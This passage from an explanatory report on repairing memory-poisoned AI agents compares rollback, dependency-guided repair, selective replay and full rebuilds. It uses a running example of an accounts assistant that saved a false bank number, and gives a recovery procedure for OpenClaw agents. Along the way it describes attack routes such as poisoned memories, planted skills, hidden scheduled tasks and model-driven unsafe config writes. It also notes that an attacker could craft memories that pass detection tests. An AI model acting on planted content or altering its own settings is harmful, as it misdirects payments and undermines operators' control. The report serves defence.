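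A replay also tests the explanation before the company commits to it. If the assistant repeatedly drafts a correct payment without one entry, the company has good evidence that the entry is the cause. It can hide the entry first and delete it later. For the accounts assistant, the best repair would be to delete the original note and correct one line in the summary. This takes a few minutes once somebody knows the right account number.

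However, deleting poisoned memories may not undo all the damage from the attacks. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues found that poisoning also made three of the five memory systems worse at recalling genuine conversations. Plans and summaries that the agent made from a poisoned memory can also remain after that memory is deleted.

### What the three methods take for granted

MemAudit can repair harm only after somebody has noticed it and recognised it as a memory problem. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) tested three log-based methods for finding the cause of a failure on 64 failures, each caused by a poisoned memory. One method attributed every failure to the model, and another classified every case as ambiguous. A company that retrained its model because of the first result would leave the poisoned memory in place. MemAudit also can't repair a false memory that hasn't yet caused an incident,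 because there is no event to replay.

DREAM and DriftGuard don't require a current incident, but they do require information about what counts as harm and success. DREAM relies on a signal that a task went well, while DriftGuard's training data must correctly label attacks, policy violations and completed tasks. Both could treat a payment as successful if it reached the wrong account without an error message.

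All three methods work best against a limited attacker. MemAudit needs poison to be fairly rare, and Liu and colleagues assume that most memories are genuine. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know how the noise test works, because an attacker who knew could try to write memories that pass it. DriftGuard may fail on attacks unlike those in its training data.

These three methods also depend on the rest of the system working correctly. MemAudit's replays are informative only if the agent's tools, instructions and search software behave as they should, and DriftGuard requires both its scoring model and the model that rewrites the text to be trustworthy. None of the three would find a change outside the memory store, such as the altered settings in Cisco's MemoryTrap attack.

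## Undoing what a poisoned memory caused: rollback and selective replay

If the company deletes only the accounts assistant's original note, the false account number remains in the day 8 summary and in the search index built from it. By day 20 the assistant may also have used the number to plan next month's payment, copied it into a spreadsheet that other agents use, or concluded that the summary is the best place to look up bank details.

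### What deletion leaves behind

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested what happens when someone deletes or corrects a memory but leaves everything the agent derived from it. On two sets of tasks, agents were still exposed to invalid memories at rates between 69.8% and 94.3%. Their method, MemoRepair, first withdraws everything derived from the bad memory, so the agent can't use it during the repair. It then rebuilds the derived memories from sources that are still valid and returns only those that pass a check. This cut exposure to zero, but only because the system had a complete record of which memories had influenced which.

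Damage can also spread through learned procedures. The survey by Lin and colleagues describes an experiment in which an agent kept learning new skills from its earlier work, some of which was based on harmful skills. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything the agent had learned from them recovered more, but not all, and required perfect knowledge of where each skill had come from.

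Deleting all derived state can remove much of an agent's useful memory, depending on how the agent writes its summaries. LinEra, another system in the survey, makes every recorded descendant of a deleted source unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73% of the derived memories when the agent summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time. The agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. An agent that keeps separate notes on a supplier's contacts, payment terms and bank account is therefore easier to repair than one that merges them.

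Chen and colleagues asked OpenClaw and Hermes agents to repair themselves, and the repairs went wrong in a similar way. The agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases but kept all the required genuine memories in only 62.5%, so they lost good memories more often than they left poison behind.

Researchers worked on this problem for ordinary computers long before agents had memories. Taser, which Ashvin Goel and colleagues presented in 2005, logged what happened on a computer, worked out which changes to its files came from an intruder, and undid those while keeping legitimate ones. Retro, presented by Taesoo Kim and colleagues in 2010, also reran legitimate actions that the intruder's changes had influenced, and skipped those it could tell were unaffected. Selective replay for agents follows the same idea, but rerunning a step usually means calling a language model again, which costs money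 and may produce a different answer.

### Rolling back to a recent checkpoint

Rollback avoids the search for derived state by restoring everything at once. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes security software that does this automatically. SafeHarness saves a checkpoint of the agent's files and memory every three steps and checks each tool call before it runs. If a language model classifies a call as the result of a planted instruction, SafeHarness blocks the call and restores the latest checkpoint. It then disables the agent's most dangerous tools until the agent has taken five safe actions in a row.

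The developers tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks with five kinds of attack. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and these are the results for its ordinary, non-reasoning mode:

| Agent design | Attack success without protection | With SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tool-using agent | 49.2% | 26.4% |
| Agent with a second agent as critic | 39.4% | 20.2% |
| Agent that learns skills as it works | 60.9% | 38.0% |

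Attacks on memory were harder to stop and still succeeded 54% of the time against the skill-learning agent, down from 70%. Against the simple agent, SafeHarness reduced their success rate from 55.5% to 36%, but a safety instruction in the prompt did nearly as well, at 39.5%.

These figures are for the whole system, which also filters inputs and restricts tools, so they don't show how much the rollback contributed. The memory attack also differed from the one on the accounts assistant. It placed a fake conversation, in which the user appeared to approve dangerous commands, at the start of the agent's context, whereas the accounts assistant had saved the poisoned memory weeks earlier.

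SafeHarness would probably do little to help the company on day 20. Nothing about the payment draft looks like an attack, so the draft would probably not trigger a rollback. If it did, the latest checkpoint would be only a few steps old and would contain both the note and the summary. Frequent checkpoints help when an attack is detected soon after it poisons the memory, but after 19 days the company needs a checkpoint from before the note arrived and a way to keep the legitimate work done since.

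### Dependency-guided repair

In August 2026, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, proposed a method that repairs only what depended on a bad memory. They assume that someone has already identified the bad memory, perhaps with a method such as MemAudit. The repair software receives that memory, the rest of the memory store, the user's requests and a log of the failed run. It then works in five steps:

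1. It builds a graph that connects memories, user requests and the agent's steps, using the identifiers in the log. It doesn't guess at missing links.
2. It follows the links forward from each bad memory, or from the step that created it. A step doesn't count as affected just because it came later.
3. It checks whether each affected item also has support from an unaffected source, such as a separate tool result. If so, it keeps the item.
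4. It deletes the bad memories and marks unsupported steps as invalid. It also quarantines an unsupported derived memory if that memory repeats a specific false fact, such as a wrong number or date. It then selects the invalid steps that could have influenced the final answer.
5. It runs the selected steps again in their original order, using the repaired memory, and reuses the results of the steps it kept.

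Steps 2 and 3 amount to

A₀ = ⋃ Reach(r(m)) for every m in F, and A = A₀ \ P

where F is the set of bad memories, r(m) is the starting point for memory m, and P is the set of items with independent support. A is what remains to be repaired.

One test case shows why replay is sometimes necessary. A shopping assistant had a poisoned memory that gave one shop's price for a product as $88.67, so it recommended another shop at $66.95. Deleting the memory didn't correct the recommendation, because the assistant still lacked the true price. The repair ran the price comparison again, found that the first shop charged $63.99, and changed the recommendation. Every other method in the test failed this case.

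The support check in step 3 keeps an item if it has one valid source, even if that source supports only part of it. The summary from day 8 draws on genuine notes about contacts and payment terms, so it would pass the check with the false account number still in it. The software might still replace the summary by running the merge again, as it did with a corrupted flight summary in one test. Listing both the note and the summary as bad memories would be safer, because the software deletes everything on that list and tries to regenerate it.

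Regenerating a memory can poison it again if the original source is still false. Wang and colleagues created their poisoned cases by altering the saved memory while the tools continued to return correct information, so running the original step again produced a clean memory. For the accounts assistant, repeating the day 1 step would save the number again unless someone first excluded the false web page.

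### 150 repairs and the failures that came back

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o. The cases included poisoned memories, outdated memories, memories about the wrong user and inaccurate summaries. A repair counted as a recovery if the new answer had all the right facts and none of the false ones. To measure recurrence, they loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the last request.

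The strongest competitor was a language model that read the failed run and wrote its own repair plan. Another method, adapted from a tool called AgentTrace, reran affected steps but left the memory unchanged.

| Method | Recovered | Recurred, share of recovered cases | Genuine memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete retrieved memories | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
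| Adapted from MemAudit | 32.0% | 29.2% | 98.0% | 10.4 |
| Adapted from AgentTrace | 60.7% | 34.1% | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Plan written by a language model | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| The same, but replaying almost every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

Dependency-guided repair recovered the most cases and used 41.8% fewer model calls than the language model's plans. But more than a quarter of its successes failed when a fresh agent used the repaired memory. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of the share of all cases that each method fixed for good:

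- Dependency-guided repair: 85.3% × (1 − 26.6%) ≈ 63%
- Plan written by a language model: 77.3% × (1 − 12.1%) ≈ 68%
- Replaying almost every step: 84.0% × (1 − 7.1%) ≈ 78%

A company that cares more about lasting repairs than the cost of model calls should therefore prefer the broad replay. The gap between the first two methods depends on the model. Both reach about 66% with Gemini 3.6 Flash, but dependency-guided repair does better with Qwen3.6-27B, at 62% against 49%.

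Most of the recurrence came from outdated memories, where 78.1% of the recovered cases failed again. In these cases an old preference, such as for economy flights, remained in memory after an update that should have replaced it, and the new preference was missing. Deleting the old preference may not have restored the new one.

The method did much better on poisoned memories, recovering 81% of the 42 cases with no recurrences. This is encouraging, but 81% is only about 34 cases. If the true recurrence rate were 5%, there would still be a 17% chance of seeing no recurrence in 34 cases.

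The benchmark also provides little evidence about repairing a summary like the one from day 8. The software found 143 derived memories that might need attention, classified 141 as having independent support, and quarantined none. The results therefore mostly measure how well the software deletes known bad memories and reruns the steps that created them.

A harder test used 50 tasks adapted from LongMemEval-V2, a benchmark for long-term memory. Every task involved at least one poisoned memory, and 45 involved two to four. Dependency-guided repair recovered 68% of the cases, with 5.9% recurrence. The method adapted from AgentTrace came second at 54%, with 3.7% recurrence, and the language model's plans recovered 26%.

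In one of these tasks, an agent had to name a button on a web page. Three memories contained the same wrong name: a record of the page, a fact taken from that record, and a short answer based on the fact. The language model's plan deleted all three, but the agent still gave the wrong name. Dependency-guided repair reread the page and produced the correct name.

### Replaying a run as if the poison had never arrived

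*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) sets a stricter standard, called execution-state unlearning. After the repair, the agent should behave exactly as it would if it had never seen the hostile content. The repair covers the agent's summaries, plans and current context, including the model's saved computations on text it has already read, but doesn't change the model itself.

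Let R_t be the agent's state after step t, and o_t what it reads in that step. Then

R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t)

where F stands for the model and the software around it. Suppose the hostile content z arrives at step τ, and the run ends at step T. The twin reads the same things, except for z. Its final state is R_T^{-z}, and a repair U is exact if

U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}

The agent and its twin are identical until step τ, so the steps before τ can stay. Any step from τ on may have used z, so the repair has to rerun all T − τ + 1 of them. If a bad page arrives at step 41 of a 50-step session, the repair reruns 10 steps instead of 50.

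To undo what a poisoned memory caused, the software needs a provenance graph to find the entry point and checkpoints it can return to. The checkpoints take up at most 4.4 KB because they only point to saved state instead of copying it.

When someone reports hostile content, the software restores the last checkpoint from before the content arrived. It then repeats the later steps with the content removed and everything else unchanged. If a tool only reads information, the software can reuse the recorded result or run the tool on a snapshot of the original environment. Tools that change something run in a simulation, and the software uses each call's identifier to avoid sending the same email or payment twice.

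Cutting only the hostile text out of the saved computations does not reliably remove its influence. When Yao and colleagues tried this, the information still leaked in up to 93% of the sessions in one set of tests. The model had processed the surrounding text while the hostile text was present, so traces remained. The agent's later actions also differed more from the twin's than they would have if the researchers had done nothing.

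### The audits

Yao and colleagues compared selective replay with nine baselines on 280 sessions from three benchmarks. They ran most of the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and confirmed the main findings on two other models of similar size.

They first gave the agent an ordinary task and checked whether the forgotten information appeared in its answer or actions. On a smaller set of sessions, they then tried six ways to draw the information out, such as asking the agent what it had been told to forget.

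The last audit looked for influence that the agent never stated. A user had asked the agent to avoid one of two similar providers, then withdrew that preference. An agent that had never been told the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time, so an agent that had forgotten it should avoid the provider at the same rate.

| Method | Leaks in ordinary tasks | Leaks under six probes | Still avoided the provider | Tokens recomputed |
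|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 100% | 36 |
| Delete the saved memory | 86–100% | – | 100% | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| Remove the source text only | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% | 200 |
| Remove the exact words everywhere | 0% | – | 100% | 220 |
| Full reset | 0% | 0% | 32% | 1,235 |
| Full reset with ordinary caching | 0% | – | 32% | 202 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0% | 32% | 133 |

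Every method that resembles the forgetting features of current products failed at least one audit. Deleting the saved memory made no difference, because the information was already in the session. Removing the exact words stopped the agent from repeating them, but the agent still acted on the withdrawn preference, which it had paraphrased in its notes.

Removing the source and everything derived from it, without a replay, also stopped the leaks in ordinary tasks. But it removed summaries and plans that the twin would have had, so the agent behaved differently afterwards.

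Selective replay matched the full reset in every audit. When the researchers held the random choices in the model's output fixed, the two methods produced identical text in all 450 comparisons. Selective replay recomputed only about a ninth as many tokens, but the saving shrinks to about a third against a full reset that uses ordinary caching, which is the fairer comparison. Even this saving requires knowing which later steps did not depend on the hostile content. In the tests, half of the later steps were independent of it. If all of them depend on it, selective replay saves nothing over a cached reset.

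This is the strongest evidence against always rebuilding a poisoned agent. If the damage is confined to what the agent has read and written, a replay can leave the agent as clean as starting over would, while keeping its legitimate work. But in these tests a full reset meant running the same session again on the same trusted software. Yao and colleagues didn't compare selective replay with reinstalling a compromised machine, and their sessions ran for only 12 turns, rather than weeks, after the hostile content arrived.

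### What a replay needs

Applying the method to the accounts assistant would mean extending it across 20 sessions. If the assistant had completed 100 sessions before day 1, and each session counts as one step, then T is 120, τ is 101, and the company has to replay 20 sessions instead of 120. This would work only under several conditions.

The log has to contain the full content of what the agent read. Hashes like those in Sharif's format aren't enough for a replay, so the company would also need the separate content store, going back to day 1. Dependency-guided repair also needs a record of every link between memories and actions, because it misses any derived memory whose link isn't in the log. Replaying everything after the entry point depends less on those links but takes more work. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the software labelled every source automatically and without error, but labels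 in a real log may be missing or wrong.

The company also has to know when the false number entered memory. If the analyst traces the number back only to the summary and starts the replay from day 7, the assistant repeats the merge on day 8 and copies the number from the original note into a new summary. When the date is uncertain, an earlier checkpoint is safer. Yao and colleagues found that starting too early made the replay longer but didn't affect the result.

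Even if the company knows the date, the replay should leave out the whole page from day 1, not only the account number. It should also keep the assistant from opening the live version.

Some of what happened between day 1 and day 20 can't be replayed exactly. Yao and colleagues' proof requires the model to make the same choices each time, but not every commercial model allows this. Wang and colleagues note that Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, doesn't let users fix its random choices. People's behavior is even harder to replay. If an employee read the false summary on day 12 and gave the assistant new instructions because of it, the replay would repeat those instructions, although the employee wouldn't have given them without the false number. Someone should check the employees' messages for such cases. The company also has to cancel the payment draft separately.

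Finally, the software that performs the replay must be intact. The web page on day 1 supplied a false fact but ran no code, so the company can reasonably trust the assistant's software, log and checkpoints if it finds no other sign of a break-in. After an attack that ran code, such as HiddenLayer's or MemoryTrap, the intruder could have altered the checkpoints or the replay software itself, and any stolen tokens would still work.

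## Rebuilding an OpenClaw agent after a compromise

In its February 2026 advice, Microsoft assumes that an OpenClaw agent will eventually read something malicious, so it tells companies to plan for recovery from the start. They should run the agent only on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer and treat that environment as disposable, reinstalling it regularly and rebuilding it at once if the agent behaves abnormally. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, Sophos security chief Ross McKerchar similarly advises running OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data.

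Microsoft doesn't say how often to reinstall or what counts as abnormal. A weekly reinstall would remove a hidden scheduled task within seven days, even if nobody had noticed it. But copying the accounts assistant's notes to the new machine every week would also copy the false account number.

### The older advice for hacked computers

Jesper Johansson argued in *Help*, a column for Windows administrators, that nobody can clean a completely compromised computer. SANS ISC, a group that tracks attacks on the internet, endorsed the advice. It reported that Johansson worked on security at Microsoft and that the column appeared on 7 May 2004.

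Installing the missing patch fixes one vulnerability but leaves any back doors the intruder has added. Removing them works only if the owner finds them all. A virus scanner has to rely on the operating system for its list of files, and an altered system can return a false list. The intruder may also have edited the logs, so the owner can't rely on them to date the attack or to tell whether the latest backup is clean. Johansson concluded that the only remedy was to "flatten and rebuild", which meant reformatting the disk and reinstalling everything.

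Two years later, a Microsoft security official suggested that businesses automate the wiping and reinstalling, as Naraine reported in *Microsoft Says Recovery from Malware Becoming Impossible* (2006). Microsoft's advice for OpenClaw cites neither article but follows the same reasoning.

Johansson allowed one exception. An owner can clean a machine if a single known virus infected it, the virus leaves no back doors, and attackers couldn't have used the same weakness remotely. Most email worms met this test because they needed a user to open an attachment.

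NIST, the US standards agency, gives more general recovery advice in its Cybersecurity Framework, and its incident response guide, SP 800-61 Revision 3, follows the same structure. One item in the framework, reproduced in Cloudaware's *RC.RP-03*, is for organisations to check backups for signs of compromise, corruption and other problems before using them. Another, according to the podcast *Framework*, is to check the restored systems before returning them to normal use.

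NIST's *Data Integrity*, a separate guide on ransomware, says that recovered data should be accurate, complete and free of malware. The accounts assistant's memory would pass a malware scan, so checking its accuracy matters most.

### Which reasons apply to agents

Most of Johansson's reasons carry over, though some apply in a different form.

| Reason in 2004 | The same problem in an agent |
|---|---|
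| A patch leaves back doors in place | Deleting a malicious skill leaves the scheduled task it created |
| Nobody can be sure of finding every back door | Changes may be in notes, settings, permissions, schedules or outside services |
| An altered system gives false answers | An agent may follow a planted instruction while checking its own memory |
| Copied data may contain a back door | A sentence in a restored note can work as an instruction |
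| The intruder may have edited the logs | This applies to logs on the agent's machine, but less to a separate audit log |
| The latest backup may include the attack | Poison may wait for weeks before it has any effect |

Cleaning the notes may not be enough, because a misled model may also have changed OpenClaw's settings. OpenClaw had a list of settings the model wasn't allowed to change, but developers added new settings without extending it. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, a misled model with access to the owner's configuration tool could therefore save unsafe changes, including some that affected how OpenClaw ran commands and where it forwarded credentials.

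Restored data is more dangerous in an agent than on an ordinary computer. McKerchar explains that much of computer security depends on keeping data separate from instructions, which language models can't reliably do. In 2004, an administrator could copy a plain text file to a clean machine with little risk that the machine would run anything in it, but an agent may follow instructions in a text file as soon as it reads them.

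An agent also tends to have more access outside its own machine. Wiping the disk doesn't revoke a stolen token or an app consent at an email provider. An agent can also poison itself again by revisiting the same web page, even if the attacker does nothing more.

The accounts assistant comes close to Johansson's exception because the web page ran no code, so cleaning or selective replay may be enough. But any other website the assistant visited could have planted something in its memory through the same browser tool. By Johansson's reasoning, finding one bad page is a good reason to look for others before trusting the rest of the memory.

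### The procedure

A company can rebuild the agent in eight steps:

1. Isolate the agent. Stop its process, cut the machine's network access and block incoming messages. Put a hold on the $40,000 draft as well, because an employee could approve it while others are investigating.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the whole disk, or take a snapshot of the virtual machine, and save the logs where the agent can't reach them. Do this before restarting the computer, which would clear OpenClaw's default log folder.
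3. Revoke the agent's credentials and app consents at the services that issued them, using a different computer.
4. Build a new machine. Install the operating system, OpenClaw and the approved skills from their official sources, and write the settings afresh. Then issue new credentials.
5. Restore only data that somebody has checked.
6. Test the agent with limited permissions. Repeat the request that went wrong, with the payment tool in a test mode.
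7. Watch for recurrence.
8. Repair the effects outside the agent, such as sent messages, payments and shared files.

A stolen token keeps working while someone copies the disk, so two people can do steps 2 and 3 at the same time, one revoking credentials and the other saving the evidence. In a follow-up column, Johansson advises a company that may take legal action to disconnect the machine and leave the rest to a forensics expert, because an amateur could make the evidence unusable in court.

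In step 6, a few successful runs don't prove much because a model's behaviour varies. A fault that appears in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of escaping ten tests:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Someone should therefore also search the accounts assistant's restored files for the false number, 40718826. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving agents more access and independence in stages, which also suits a rebuilt agent. The assistant could spend its first weeks preparing payments that a person checks against the accounts system.

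The length of step 7 depends on how the attack worked. The false number had no effect for 19 days, so a quiet week after the rebuild would be weak evidence that it worked. The company would be safer watching until the assistant has prepared at least one payment to each supplier. Meanwhile, a script can search every memory write for the false number and the address of the web page. The company should also ask its service providers to report any attempt to use a revoked token. If the old machine is off, such an attempt probably means someone else has a copy of the token.

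For step 8, the company can list everything the assistant sent or changed from day 1 on, starting with items that contain the false number. If the assistant emailed the supplier summary to a colleague on day 10, the colleague needs a correction, because repairing the assistant won't correct that email.

### What OpenClaw's own instructions cover

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* gives instructions for owners who suspect a compromise, and these match the start of the procedure well. The owner stops the software, closes its control service to outsiders, restricts who can message the agent and changes the credentials. The owner then reviews the logs, transcripts and recent settings, runs a security audit and collects evidence for a report.

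The instructions don't tell owners to rebuild the agent or review its memory. An owner who followed only this page could change every password and still leave the false account number in place. The page also doesn't mention app consents, which Microsoft wants companies to review after a compromise.

OpenClaw's page has the owner change credentials on the existing installation, but an intruder who still controls that machine may be able to read the new ones. It is safer to revoke the old credentials immediately and issue replacements only once the new machine is ready.

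Owners may also look for transcripts in the wrong place. On its incident page, OpenClaw directs them to files in a sessions folder, but in its description of the agent workspace, it puts transcripts in the agent's database and reserves the folder for old and archived material. The two pages may describe different versions, so an investigator should copy both the database and the folder. The list of standard workspace files also omits HEARTBEAT.md, which HiddenLayer used to keep its access, so a reviewer using only that list could miss an old copy.

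Copying the disk preserves evidence that OpenClaw's backup command leaves out. According to OpenClaw, a full archive skips many log and transcript files because the software may be writing to them at the time. The command also compacts the databases, which removes traces of deleted entries that a forensics expert might have recovered. The database copies omit the queue of outgoing messages, so a restored agent won't resend old ones, but someone has to check whether any legitimate messages were never sent.

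### Workspace backup or full backup

The choice of backup determines what the new agent inherits.

| Backup | What it restores | What an attacker could have left in it |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace folder | Instructions, notes and workspace skills | False facts, planted rules, malicious skills |
| Full archive | The same, plus settings, credentials, schedules and plugin code | Unsafe settings, hidden tasks and stolen tokens as well |
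| Scheduled database backup sent to an online Git repository | Transcripts, schedules and other database records, without most credentials by default | Hidden tasks and planted standing intents |

Microsoft says a full backup makes restoration easier but may be unsuitable if someone has stolen the credentials. The workspace backup omits the credentials but includes the agent's memory, so restoring it without checking it first could bring back the malicious content that prompted the rebuild.

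If two skills have the same name, OpenClaw uses the one in the workspace. A malicious skill in a restored workspace could therefore override a clean copy that the owner had just installed from an official source. The owner should leave the old skills folder out of the restore and reinstall each approved skill.

The safest approach is to copy individual text files from the old workspace after someone has read them, and to set up schedules and permissions from scratch. The new agent can then build its search index from those files. This takes longer than restoring an archive, but the attacker's changes are less likely to carry over unnoticed.

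OpenClaw restores a full archive into an empty folder and never overwrites the live installation, so the owner can inspect the files before the agent reads them. The built-in "verify" command is not enough for this inspection. It checks that the archive is complete and its databases are undamaged, so it would still pass an archive containing a note with a false account number.

### Fourteen days of tainted snapshots

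Suppose the company saves a snapshot of the accounts assistant every evening and keeps each one for 14 days. On the afternoon of day 20, it has snapshots from days 6 to 19. All 14 contain the original note with the false number, and the 12 from day 8 onwards also contain the supplier summary. The company has already deleted the last clean snapshot, which it saved on the evening before day 1.

To have a clean snapshot, the company needs

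age of the oldest snapshot > time since the entry point

It can meet this condition without keeping every snapshot for months. OpenClaw's *Backups* gives an example that keeps seven daily, four weekly and twelve monthly backups. In the earlier log record, the assistant opened the web page on day 1, 2 September 2026, so day 20 is 21 September. By then, the daily backups go back only to 14 September. But OpenClaw also keeps the newest backup from each of the last twelve months, so the company still has the one from 31 August, which predates the visit.

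After a year, this schedule keeps 21 backups instead of 14, and the oldest is almost a year old. The seven extra backups are worth keeping for an agent whose memory might hold a falsehood that hasn't yet affected its behavior. OpenClaw deletes no backups unless the owner sets retention limits, so an owner who sets none would also have the clean backup.

Even an old backup may have been altered. To make scheduled offsite backups, OpenClaw needs the storage credentials on the agent's machine. An intruder who can run code there might use those credentials to change or delete earlier backups. Storage that blocks changes and deletions for a fixed period would protect the backups.

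### What to put back

| | Restore nothing | Restore facts but no instructions | Restore the 31 August backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| False account number | Gone | Returns unless someone checks it | Gone |
| Planted rules, skills and schedules | Gone | Gone, if the reviewer recognises them | Any from before 31 August return |
| Legitimate memory lost | All of it | Preferences and working rules | Everything since 31 August |
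| Main work for the company | Entering essential facts again | Checking every fact | Finding facts that are now out of date |

Restoring facts but not instructions would stop many attacks on OpenClaw, but it fails in the running example because the poison is a fact. Facts can also be hard to tell apart from instructions. "This supplier expects payment on the same day" looks like a fact, but it could lead the assistant to hurry a payment.

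Restoring the old backup could also erase legitimate changes. If a different supplier legitimately changed its bank account on day 10, the restored assistant would have the old number. The company would also have to reapply any deletion requests made since August.

In the follow-up column, Johansson describes a way to recover newer data without trusting all of it. The administrator restores the last trusted backup to an isolated computer, copies the newer data there and uses a program to list the differences. The person responsible for each piece of data then approves or rejects the changes, and the company adds only the approved ones to the clean backup. Johansson admits that this is slow.

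This method suits the accounts assistant well. If the assistant saved ten memories a day, the reviewers would have about 200 changes to read. The accounts department would check the bank details against the accounts system, and the employees who work with each supplier would check the contacts. Two of the changes, the note and the summary, would contain the false number.

Dave Howe (2004) made a similar case for saving data in a mailing-list reply to Johansson's first column. He advised checking the data on a clean system before starting any program that might execute part of it, with special attention to lists of users and their access. For an agent, this means reading the files in an ordinary text editor before the model sees them. The reviewer should start with the files that record who the owner is and whom the agent trusts.

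### When a rebuild is worth the cost

Rebuilding usually costs more than cleaning but makes recurrence less likely. Let p be the chance of recurrence after cleaning, q the chance after rebuilding, L the loss if the attack recurs, and C the extra cost of rebuilding. The expected costs, leaving out work that both options require, are

cleaning: pL

rebuilding: C + qL

Rebuilding is cheaper on average if

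(p − q)L > C

Suppose p = 0.20, q = 0.02 and C = $3,000. The extra cost might be 30 hours of work at $100 an hour: 10 hours to check the memory, 12 to reinstall and test the agent, and 8 to prepare payments by hand in the meantime. None of these numbers comes from a study.

| Loss if the attack recurs | Expected saving from a rebuild, (p − q)L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,800 | Clean |
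| $16,667 | $3,000 | Equal |
| $40,000 | $7,200 | Rebuild |

The result depends heavily on p, which a company can only estimate. With a possible loss of $40,000, rebuilding is worthwhile if p is above 9.5%. If the analyst has traced the false number to one web page, found every copy and seen no sign of other tampering, p might be as low as 5%. The expected saving from a rebuild would be only $1,200, so cleaning would be the better choice. If the agent ran an attacker's program, a rebuild is almost always better, because p would be much higher and L would include everything the agent's credentials can reach.

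q depends on what the company restores. If it installs a new machine and copies the old workspace across unchecked, the false number is as likely as before to cause another bad payment. q is then about equal to p, and the company has spent $3,000 and gained nothing. If the company needs to save money, it is therefore better to cut other parts of the rebuild before cutting the hours spent checking memory.

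The rule also shows a difficulty with rebuilding immediately after any abnormal behaviour. Let s be the chance that the agent really is compromised. The condition becomes

s(p − q)L > C

With the numbers above and a loss of $40,000, s has to be at least 42% for a $3,000 rebuild to be worth its cost. In the earlier example of a busy detector, only 1.9% of alarms were real, so if the agent were rebuilt after every alarm, each rebuild would prevent about $137 in losses on average. It makes more sense to pause the agent at once, which costs little, and have a person look at the evidence before ordering a rebuild.

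Microsoft's advice works better if rebuilding is cheap. A company that keeps a ready-made virtual machine, a written list of settings and a recently checked copy of the memory might replace an agent for less than $137. It could then rebuild on weak evidence of a compromise and investigate the saved disk afterwards.

The formula somewhat understates the case for rebuilding. It treats a certain cost of $3,000 as equal to a 7.5% chance of losing $40,000, but a small company might not survive the larger loss. It also counts only one recurrence, and a false number that goes unnoticed could misdirect several payments.

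### Lost knowledge, downtime and reinfection

A full rebuild could discard months of useful memories to remove one bad line, a loss that selective replay may avoid. If the company does rebuild, it can keep the old memory in an archive that the new assistant can't read. Employees can then look up individual facts there, check them, and pass them on to the assistant.

The company can also reduce the loss beforehand by keeping important facts outside the agent's notes. Johansson didn't back up employees' computers on a company network, because employees were supposed to keep their data on servers. Similarly, the accounts assistant could look up bank details in the accounts system each time instead of saving them in its notes. A rebuild would then lose fewer important facts, and a web page would have less chance to replace a correct fact with a false one.

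Downtime was once a strong argument against rebuilding. Slides from the Black Hat security conference (2009) estimated that shutting down and rebuilding a whole company network would take one to four months, during which people couldn't work. Rebuilding the network while it stayed online let intruders keep stealing data and gave them a chance to return. A single agent on its own virtual machine is much easier to replace, and employees can usually do its most urgent work by hand. A company that depends on dozens of agents would have more trouble, especially if they share memory and have to go offline together. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing recovery procedures in advance, which would also give the company a realistic estimate of the downtime.

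Reinfection is harder to prevent, because a clean agent can visit the same page on its first day and save the same false number. OpenAI had a similar problem in July. After it replaced its package server, agents soon started a new message board on the replacement.

It is better to find out how an agent was compromised before it goes back online. Microsoft's *Malware Removal Starter Kit* (2007) recommended investigating how malicious software had reached a computer once the computer was working again. The company should block the web page and check what else the assistant saved from it. The attacker could still use another address, so a person should keep confirming new bank details with suppliers after the rebuild. If the analyst never finds the page, the rebuilt assistant can still prepare payments from the accounts system, but should do so without web access.
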